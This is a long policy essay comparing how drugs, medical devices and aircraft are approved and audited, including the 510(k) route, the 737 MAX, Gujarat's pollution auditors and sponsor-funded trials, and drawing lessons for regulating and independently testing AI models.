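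In 2026 the FDA approved a wider use of the diabetes drug teplizumab because it preserved C-peptide, a sign of how much insulin the body still makes. HCPLive (2026) reported that continued approval depends on confirmatory data. In the main trial, patients on the drug did not need significantly less insulin than those on a placebo, so how much they benefit is still uncertain. Research described in RAPS's *Study* showed that regulators in other countries used different evidence thresholds for cancer drugs that the FDA had approved first.

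A confirmatory trial may take years, and withdrawing approval after a failed trial may take years more. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. A 2022 law allows the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

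After a drug is approved, the company has less to gain from another trial, and patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to risk getting a placebo. This may partly explain the low completion rate that Moore and Furberg found for post-approval studies of drugs approved in 2008, though they looked at new drugs in general, not just those with accelerated approval.

The FDA monitors drugs after they go on sale, partly by searching electronic health records for patterns of harm. The AI Now Institute considers the agency's powers at this stage much weaker than its power to refuse approval, and its record of using them worse. Doctors and insurers provide a second check, because they can refuse to prescribe a drug or pay for it. AI has fewer such intermediaries, and many people use models that no professional chose for them.

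### What people learn from an approval gate

The AI Now Institute argues that regulators should design an approval system to produce information as well as block dangerous products. It draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

Doctors can prescribe a drug for decades without discovering that it doesn't work. The effectiveness rule introduced in 1962 also applied to drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, so the FDA asked expert panels to review them. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including some that doctors had prescribed for decades.

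The information can also help people other than the buyer. The FDA publishes analyses that sometimes contradict the company's conclusions, and a 2007 law required both the agency and companies to disclose more. Other researchers can then avoid repeating a failed idea. But Kaplan found that, on average, results took longer than the one-year legal limit to become public.

One objection is that this supports only compulsory testing and disclosure, which a law could require without giving anyone a veto. The AI Now Institute would answer that companies have the strongest reason to comply while they are waiting for permission to sell. The unfinished post-approval studies fit that view, though a testing law with heavy penalties might secure more compliance than those commitments did.

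The institute makes a similar case for AI, arguing that developers have little incentive to reveal how their models work and that red teaming lets them choose what to test and how. Red teaming also looks only for failures. The institute wants developers to provide evidence of benefits too, because regulators need it to weigh the benefits against the risks.

But a drug trial tests a narrow claim. The heart-failure pill is tested for one disease, at a set dose, against one main outcome, all agreed before the trial begins. A general-purpose model has no equivalent label, and its developer might not say specifically what it is for, so most of its uses are in effect off-label. For this reason the AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. For general models,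 it would require at least clear documentation, including of the training data, and it suggests that financial regulators' methods for handling systemic risk may be a better guide.

This problem is smaller if a regulator asks only about a few severe dangers. It could ask, for example, whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. That question is much narrower than whether the model is good for society, and answering it would be useful even if the broader question went unanswered.

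The FDA did not have modern trials when Congress first gave it a veto over new drugs in 1938. Carpenter and Ezell describe how its standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental design. An AI regulator could likewise start with crude tests and refine them with use, but its early decisions would be no more reliable than those tests.

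## Devices and aircraft: approval by similarity and by delegates

Trials on the scale of drug trials would cost more than many products are worth, so regulators have found cheaper ways to review products before they go on sale. The FDA lets most medical devices onto the market because they resemble devices already on sale. European governments have private bodies certify devices, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its checking. These methods save a lot of time and money, but they have let through products that injured or killed people.

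### Clearing a device by comparison

In 1976 Congress sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA). To get it, the company has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with a clinical trial.

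To sell a Class II device, a company usually files a 510(k) submission showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance in tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

The device counts in this table come from *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). The review times are FDA targets.

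| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company must show | The device is substantially equivalent to one on sale | The device is safe and effective |
| Usual evidence | Laboratory tests and a written comparison | A clinical trial |
| New devices per year, 2008 to 2017 | 2,825 | 31 |
| Share of new devices | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Target for FDA review | 90 days | 180 days, or 320 with an outside advisory panel |

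The review clock stops while a company answers the FDA's questions, so the wait is often longer than the official review time. The balance between the routes has changed little, and *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations Under the US Food* (2023) describes 510(k) as the route for nearly all devices.

The cheaper route makes sense for a pump that differs from last year's only in its battery, because a trial would mostly repeat what doctors already know. But *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that a finding of equivalence supports only the claim that a new device is no worse than its predicate, which may itself be dangerous. The earliest predicates were devices on sale before 1976, and many of them had never been assessed for safety.

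### A hip with 95 ancestors

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the earlier devices behind the 510(k) clearance of the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Hips of this type were in Class III, but Congress had temporarily let existing types of Class III device use the 510(k) route. In 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending the exception. At the end of 2012, 19 types could still use it.

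The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant, in July 2008 without a clinical study. DePuy pointed to earlier devices with a similar surface, a similar metal-on-metal joint and a similar though smaller ball. No earlier device had combined all three, as RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains. The implant's family tree of similar devices contained 95 devices and went back more than five decades. It traced back to three metal hips from before 1976, which had long been out of use because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

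The ASR XL was already on sale abroad, and in September 2008 Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons there were replacing it at a high rate. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate of repeat surgery within five years at about 13%, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide that year.

Ardaugh and his co-authors think a trial might have caught the problem, which was visible in the Australian data after nine months. But a typical pivotal study of a high-risk device follows patients for only six to nine months, according to research reported in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical* (Craven, 2026). A study of that length could have ended just before the failures became obvious.

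Surgical mesh got through in another way, as a familiar material put to a new use. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* describes how the ProteGen sling, a pelvic floor implant, had a hernia mesh as its predicate, although nobody had tested that mesh in the pelvic floor. Makers of later pelvic meshes used the sling as their predicate. In 2016 the FDA moved transvaginal mesh into Class III.

Small differences can also add up without any single bad decision. If each version is riskier than the last by a fraction *r*, the risk after *n* versions is (1 + *r*)ⁿ times the original. Most tests would not detect a 3% increase, but 24 such increases would double the risk (1.03²⁴ ≈ 2.03).

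### Recalls by route

The 510(k) route's share of serious recalls is poor evidence that the route is too lenient. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a systematic review, describes a well-known finding that 80 of 113 very serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved 510(k) devices, but about 99% of new devices take that route.

Dubin and colleagues compared the two routes properly by tracking every device that came through either one from 2008 to 2017, following it until the end of 2019, and accounting for how long it had been on sale.

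| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled for the most serious reasons | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Devices with full approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as devices cleared by similarity, and 7.3 times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind. Dubin and colleagues had expected the opposite. They think some earlier studies made recalls of fully approved devices look rarer by counting each approved modification as a separate device.

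Recall data don't show that full approval is useless. A faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill its owner than a faulty wheelchair, and the FDA also watches high-risk devices more closely after approval. To measure the effect of full approval, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the same devices had taken the other route, which recall data don't show.

Even the stricter approval route seems to miss many problems. The research that Craven reported covered 193 high-risk devices approved from 2014 to 2023, and 35% of them later had a serious recall. Nearly 72% of the recalls had causes that existed before the devices went on sale, most often in the design. Weak trials may be part of the explanation. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the ASR XL, said in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even full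 approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial. Craven reported that a third of the devices whose main study had no comparison group later had a recall of the most serious kind, compared with 6% of those whose main study had a comparison group treated at the same time.

Comparing 510(k) devices with each other is a better way to test whether approval by similarity passes on faults. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations Under the US Food* found that devices whose predicates had had a very serious recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k)* (2023), which covered 35,176 devices, found that citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with an increase of 9 percentage points in the chance of a recall, from an average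 of 11%. Fewer than 1% of devices cited such predicates. Careless manufacturers, rather than inherited faults, might explain some of the pattern, since companies often use their own older products as predicates.

The problem continued after the ASR XL. Of 51 hip devices approved in the year to May 2020, 32 had a predicate in their ancestry that had been recalled for a design fault, according to *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval*. This figure overstates the problem, because many of the links are indirect and a hip with dozens of ancestors will probably have one that was recalled.

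### Europe's private certifiers

The European Union has no equivalent of the FDA for devices. The maker of a riskier device chooses a private organisation called a notified body and pays it to assess the product and the factory. If both pass, the company can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. National authorities supervise the notified bodies but don't normally review the device themselves.

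The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, to make breast implants with medical-grade silicone. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its regular visits in advance, so employees could hide the gel and prepare the paperwork. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then some 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

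A government inspector who announced each visit might have missed the fraud too. New York's restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced for this reason. European law allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, but in 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that they had no general duty to do so.

Notified bodies competed for manufacturers' business, so a strict one could lose clients to the others. In 2012 undercover reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a metal hip with flaws like the ASR's and found a notified body willing to pass it. Experiments with auditors in other industries also suggest that it matters who chooses and pays them.

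The EU adopted a stricter law in 2017 and began to apply it in 2021. Notified bodies now have to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and manufacturers need better clinical evidence. For some of the riskiest devices, a panel of outside experts also reviews the notified body's assessment. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. Far fewer bodies qualified under the new rules at first, and a backlog formed even though private firms were doing the work. In 2023 the EU responded by giving many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

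### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has to certify each new aircraft design. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it appoint employees of the manufacturer to do some of the work. At Boeing about 1,500 people had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

The FAA also approved the 737 MAX by similarity, as an amendment to a certificate first issued in 1967. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without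 fully understanding how Boeing had expanded it.

False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and had called the result catastrophic. Several employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of such employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

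This is strong evidence against that way of delegating, but it's less clear that delegation itself was the mistake. The FAA had delegated work for decades, and in the nine years before the Lion Air crash only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. The employees who knew about a problem worked for Boeing, and the FAA depended on them to report it.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tried to improve safety reporting. It made the FAA vet the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, banned managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also barred the FAA from delegating the approval of certain new safety-critical features until it had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react.

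In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold it. The FAA limited production and increased its inspections, but in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority to do certification work for another three years. In September 2025 it also began letting Boeing sign off some finished aircraft again, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. This could be useful if the FAA compares what its inspectors and Boeing's find.

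### Agreeing changes in advance

A significant change to a medical device ordinarily needs a new 510(k) or a supplement to its PMA. That's awkward for AI devices because software companies want to keep improving their products after approval, whereas a hip implant stays the same. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, mostly through the 510(k) route.

A company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device. Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker expects to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The plan would set out what data the company will add, which scans it will test the new version on, and what share of strokes the program must still detect. If the new version passes, the company can release it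 without another application. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails, or one that also looks for tumours.

The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and was accepting such plans by 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The law also bars companies from using a version changed under a plan as the predicate for a new device, which limits the gradual accumulation of changes that led to the ASR XL.

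### The FDA's ideas for generative AI devices

A plan like this is harder to write for a chatbot, because people can ask it anything and it may answer the same question differently each time. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, cites one narrow, clinician-supervised product that the agency cleared in December 2025.

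In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on changing an insulin dose is high risk even if the software adds "talk to your doctor."

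Testing would proceed in stages, somewhat like a doctor's training. The device would first go through standard tests of its medical knowledge and safety behaviour. A device that sent every patient to the emergency department would fail. The company would then check the device in more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one option, "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside real care without affecting it. The riskiest devices might need a clinical study. The FDA also asks whether independent parties could run some of the tests or look after the test data.

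The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours the trade, since monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted and companies don't have to pay for as much evidence before they have revenue. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

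The poor completion rate of post-approval drug studies is a reason for caution here. But monitoring software is easier than running a trial, because the company already has the data and doesn't need to recruit patients. The trade looks reasonable if the FDA can see the results directly and suspend the product quickly.

Many of these devices would run on another company's general model, and that company might update the model without the device maker's agreement. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, so the device maker would have to detect such changes, perhaps relying in part on its contract with the model developer. The paper also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information for device makers to cite.

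RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments on the paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supported the two measures of risk but wanted clearer criteria for applying them. It warned that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to base their designs on the boundaries instead of the risk.

### Models that change every few weeks

Even the FDA's faster route is too slow for a frontier model that changes every three weeks. By the end of a 90-day review, the developer would have four newer versions. A change plan could cover many of these updates. The regulator would approve a model along with tests and limits, and the developer could release any new version that passed the tests and stayed within the limits. A version that crossed a limit, for instance by giving much more help with a cyberattack, would need a full review.

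The tests should compare each version with the one the regulator approved. If the developer compared it only with the previous version, two years of monthly updates would be 24 chances for a small increase in risk to go unnoticed. The FDA's paper likewise suggests retesting a changed device and comparing the results with the original ones.

A change plan works best when the developer can predict what a change will do. Retraining a stroke program on more scans won't give it unrelated abilities, but further training of a general model can produce abilities that nobody planned, such as writing malware. A change plan for a general model would therefore need tests for dangers well beyond the update's purpose, and the regulator would still need a rule for what counts as a new model.

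Approving a frontier model because it resembles one already on sale would be riskier. Today's models, which no regulator has found safe, would become the first predicates, as the hip implants of the 1970s did. One reasonable argument for this approach is that blocking a model may prevent little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one. But each release would then make it easier to justify a slightly more dangerous model next.

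With updates this frequent, the developer's own staff would probably run most of the tests. After the 737 MAX, a regulator should at least insist on seeing the raw results and talking directly to the people who ran the tests, and it would need enough expertise to notice when something was missing. It would also need the power to withdraw a version that proved dangerous. Open-weight models can't be recalled once released, so the lighter process would not suit them.

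## Who tests and who pays: what conflicts of interest do to results

The best experiment on how much a conflict of interest changes a tester's reports took place among polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Medicine provides more evidence, because companies and outsiders often test the same drugs.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996, in response to a view that government inspections were failing, the state's High Court ordered many of the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board.

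The board, the auditors and the plants all privately agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules were strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average. Taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

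Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The others got a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
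3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. A reading just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

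The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports led plants to cut pollution only where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over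 ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with the auditors.

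### The same drug under different funders

Company-funded drug trials tend to have better results than other trials, but that alone doesn't prove bias, because companies may fund trials of better drugs or test them against weaker alternatives. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that companies do both, and removed these effects by using trials that compared the same drugs but had different funders.

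The antidepressant Effexor beat its competitor Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, and its chance of being the best performer in the trial rose from 39% to about 67%.

A larger review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers on drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. But standard quality checks found no general weakness in how the industry studies were run, and these studies were better at blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who is getting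 which treatment). Unlike Oostrom's comparison, this review didn't hold the drugs constant, so some of the gap may reflect which products companies chose to test.

Newer research shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

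Oostrom found that most of the sponsorship bias came from publication, because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen the dosage, trial length, patients' ages or other features she could observe to favour their drugs.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The comparison could show selective publication directly because the FDA had the full record. Companies had to register with the agency every trial they meant to use in an application, state in advance how they would analyse it, and then submit the results with the raw data.

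| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% of the trials it reviewed positive. Eleven trials were published as favourable although the drug had failed on the main outcome chosen beforehand. Nine of those articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better one. Overall, the drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and his co-authors couldn't tell how much of this was due to the companies and how much to journals rejecting disappointing results.

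Selective reporting can make even a useless product look good. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing any one trial, so a company that ran 20 trials would have about a 40% chance of at least one success to publish (1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40). Twenty drug trials would take years and cost a lot of money, but an AI developer could run a safety test 20 different ways in a day and report only the version in which its model looked least dangerous.

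Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance, and a 2007 US law requires companies to report results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals now reported 47% of the unfavourable trials accurately, up from 11%, and exaggerated the drugs' effects about half as much, though the newer group included only 15 unfavourable trials. Oostrom also found less bias after registration became the norm, but attitudes to openness were changing at the same time.

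For drugs, it seems to matter more that someone outside the company sees all the results than who runs the trial. This is the main defence of letting AI developers run their own safety tests. A regulator could require developers to list their tests in advance and submit the raw results of every one. The defence is only partial, because a developer can run other tests privately first, and because the drug system also relies on trial methods that experts broadly agree on.

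### Two food plants that passed

American food producers often hire private auditors because a supermarket or manufacturer insists on it.

In 2008 and 2009, products from the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) spread salmonella across the United States. At least 691 people had fallen ill by March 2009, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Kellogg, which bought from PCA, had relied partly on audits by AIB International, a firm that PCA paid. Supermarket News reported Kellogg's testimony that AIB's 2007 and 2008 audits of PCA's Georgia plant mentioned none of the problems that regulators later found. Nestlé's own auditors had visited the same plant in 2002 and found rodent droppings and no plan for dealing with salmonella, and Nestlé refused to buy.

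The contrast doesn't prove that the payment caused AIB's favourable reports. Nestlé visited about five years earlier, and the plant could have changed since then. Schmit (2009) reported in USA Today that government regulators had also found nothing major wrong there before the outbreak. AIB's president said in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) that another auditor had also given PCA a glowing report in 2008.

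Nestlé also had a stake in the result. It had reason to look for problems, because a contaminated ingredient would have been a disaster for the company. Kellogg's recall cost it $65 million to $70 million, while AIB's standard audit cost about $1,000, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*. A buyer that would be harmed by a mistake can be an excellent tester. Testing by buyers helps less with the worst dangers of AI, because a business that buys access to a model would suffer little of the harm if a stranger used the same model to make a weapon.

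In the second case, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak in 2011 that killed 30 people. The farm had picked its auditor, Primus Labs, from a retailer's approved list, and Primus had subcontracted the audit. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes a four-hour audit in July 2011 that gave the packing plant a score of 96% and a rating of "superior". Weeks later FDA inspectors found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the plant.

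The subcontractor's president had an obvious conflict of interest, since he had both audited the farm and consulted for it. The owners said he had also suggested replacing the machine that cooled the melons. The farm then bought equipment designed for potatoes, which the FDA later named as a probable cause of the contamination. He told the committee he didn't remember whether he had given any advice. Primus passed 98.7% of the facilities it audited in 2010.

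But the auditor did notice another probable cause, and wrote on the front page of his report that the farm put no disinfectant in its washing water. He took off no points, because Primus scored only breaches of FDA regulations, and the FDA's advice on washing melons was nonbinding guidance. An independent auditor using the same score sheet would have given the same 96%. Someone also has to decide what a test of an AI model covers and which findings count against the model, whoever does the testing.

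### When honesty pays

A small model helps to explain why the Gujarat changes worked together. Let *p* be the chance that someone catches a false report, *L* what the tester then loses, and *F* the future fees it would lose by telling the truth. A tester that cares only about money reports honestly when

*p* × *L* > *F*

Suppose an auditor has 15 clients, the most that one team could take in Gujarat, and each pays 24,000 rupees a year. One client is over the pollution limit and will hire someone else next year if the report says so, so *F* is 24,000. If the board catches a false report, it suspends the auditor for a year, so *L* is 15 × 24,000 = 360,000. The auditor makes more money by being honest only if *p* is above 6.7% (24,000 ÷ 360,000). The board hardly looked at the reports, so *p* might have been 2%. The expected penalty for lying would then be 7,200 rupees, which is less than the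 24,000 the auditor would lose by being honest.

An auditor who invents the readings also saves the cost of taking them, *C*, which we assume is 20,000 rupees. The condition then becomes *p* × *L* > *F* + *C*.

| Arrangement | Expected penalty (*p* × *L*) | Gain from a false report (*F* + *C*) | Does honesty pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant chooses the auditor, 2% chance of detection | 7,200 | 44,000 | No |
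| Plant chooses the auditor, 20% chance of detection | 72,000 | 44,000 | Yes |
| Authority assigns and pays the auditor, 2% chance | 7,200 | 20,000 | No |
| Authority assigns and pays the auditor, 20% chance | 72,000 | 20,000 | Yes |

Assigning the auditor removes its reason to please the plant, but without repeat checks it can still save money by making up the numbers. Repeat checks alone look sufficient in the table only because just one client wants a false report. If ten of the fifteen clients do, the auditor gains 440,000 rupees by lying for all ten. That is more than the whole penalty, so it would lie even if it were certain to be caught. If an authority assigns and pays the auditor, the gain from ten false reports falls to 200,000 rupees. With a 20% chance of a check on each report, the chance that at least one check exposes the auditor is about 89%. The expected penalty is then about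 321,000 rupees, so the auditor is better off reporting honestly.

Other reforms change the same terms. Publishing raw results and protecting whistleblowers raise *p*. Fines and legal liability raise *L*, and so does a bonus for accuracy, because an inaccurate auditor loses it. In Gujarat, an auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit. A long contract that the client can't cancel lowers *F*.

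The suspension and the 2% are guesses, and the model treats fees as pure profit. It also leaves out professional pride, which keeps many testers honest even when lying would be more profitable. There is some evidence, though, that the size of the fees matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

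Defenders of the usual arrangement argue that a tester needs a good reputation, because nobody will trust a certificate from a firm that passes everyone. This is a real part of *L*. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more, even in Gujarat. Costco stopped accepting AIB's audits after the peanut recalls, but by then people had become ill. Reputation also protects the public only if the people relying on a report can find out that it was wrong, and the plants buying audits in Gujarat often preferred a lenient auditor.

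Two of the terms look worrying for AI. Few companies develop frontier models, so a tester that lived on their fees would depend heavily on each one. The 6.7% threshold assumes a tester with fifteen equal clients. If it had four, the chance of detection would have to exceed 25% to deter it from misreporting, even if it would lose all four when caught. Random assignment would also help less than it did in Gujarat, because the same few testers and developers would be paired repeatedly.

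The chance of detection could be close to zero if only the developer can give access to the model, since nobody could repeat a test without its consent. A regulator with its own right of access would have a better chance. Repeat checks would also be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a stored copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But two teams that get matching results may both be using a test that misses the danger.

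### Conflicts that don't involve a fee

Even an unpaid tester is not independent if it needs the developer's permission to examine the next model. In the honesty condition, losing that access counts in the same way as losing fees. Government testers have conflicts of interest too, even if they charge nothing.

| Conflict | How it can affect a private tester | How it can affect a government tester |
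| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees | An unwelcome report costs it the client | Companies' fees may fund the agency's reviews, as they partly do at the FDA |
| Dependence on access | The developer can refuse to share its next model | The same, unless the law lets the agency demand access |
| Job moves | Staff may hope to work for the company they are testing | Officials may hope for a better-paid job in the industry |
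| Political pressure | A government client or funder may want a certain answer | A minister or agency head may want a product approved or blocked |
| Prior conviction | A group founded to warn about a danger may expect to find it | An agency that approved a product may not want to learn that it was wrong |

Prior conviction is the hardest of these to detect, because the tester may be sincere. A company engineer who has spent two years on a model may explain away a bad result, while a campaigner may take an ambiguous one as proof of danger. Duflo and colleagues discuss research by Bazerman and others arguing that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can overcome at least some of this bias, since the same firms reported more honestly when the rules changed.

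Government testers have two advantages. They usually can't lose a client by reporting the truth, and a law can give them access that no company may withdraw. But their own managers can still overrule them, as FAA managers overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's request. Government testers can also fail without any conflict of interest. Regulators missed the problems at PCA, and Gujarat turned to private auditors because people thought state inspections weren't working.

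Every tester has some stake in the result, so testers should have different stakes. If a developer's own team and a group suspicious of the developer both find that a model can't help with a cyberattack, their agreement is stronger evidence than matching reports from two firms the developer pays. This works only if both groups get proper access and enough time, and neither sees the other's findings before reaching its own.

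### Judging a tester

These questions apply to a company's own safety team as well as to outside firms and government agencies:

- Who chose the tester, and can the company replace it after a bad result?
- Who pays, and is the fee high enough to do the work properly? In Gujarat the usual price was too low for honest measurement.
- How much of the tester's income comes from this company or its industry?
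- Could the company refuse access next time?
- Does the tester also sell the company advice, or do its staff move to and from the company?
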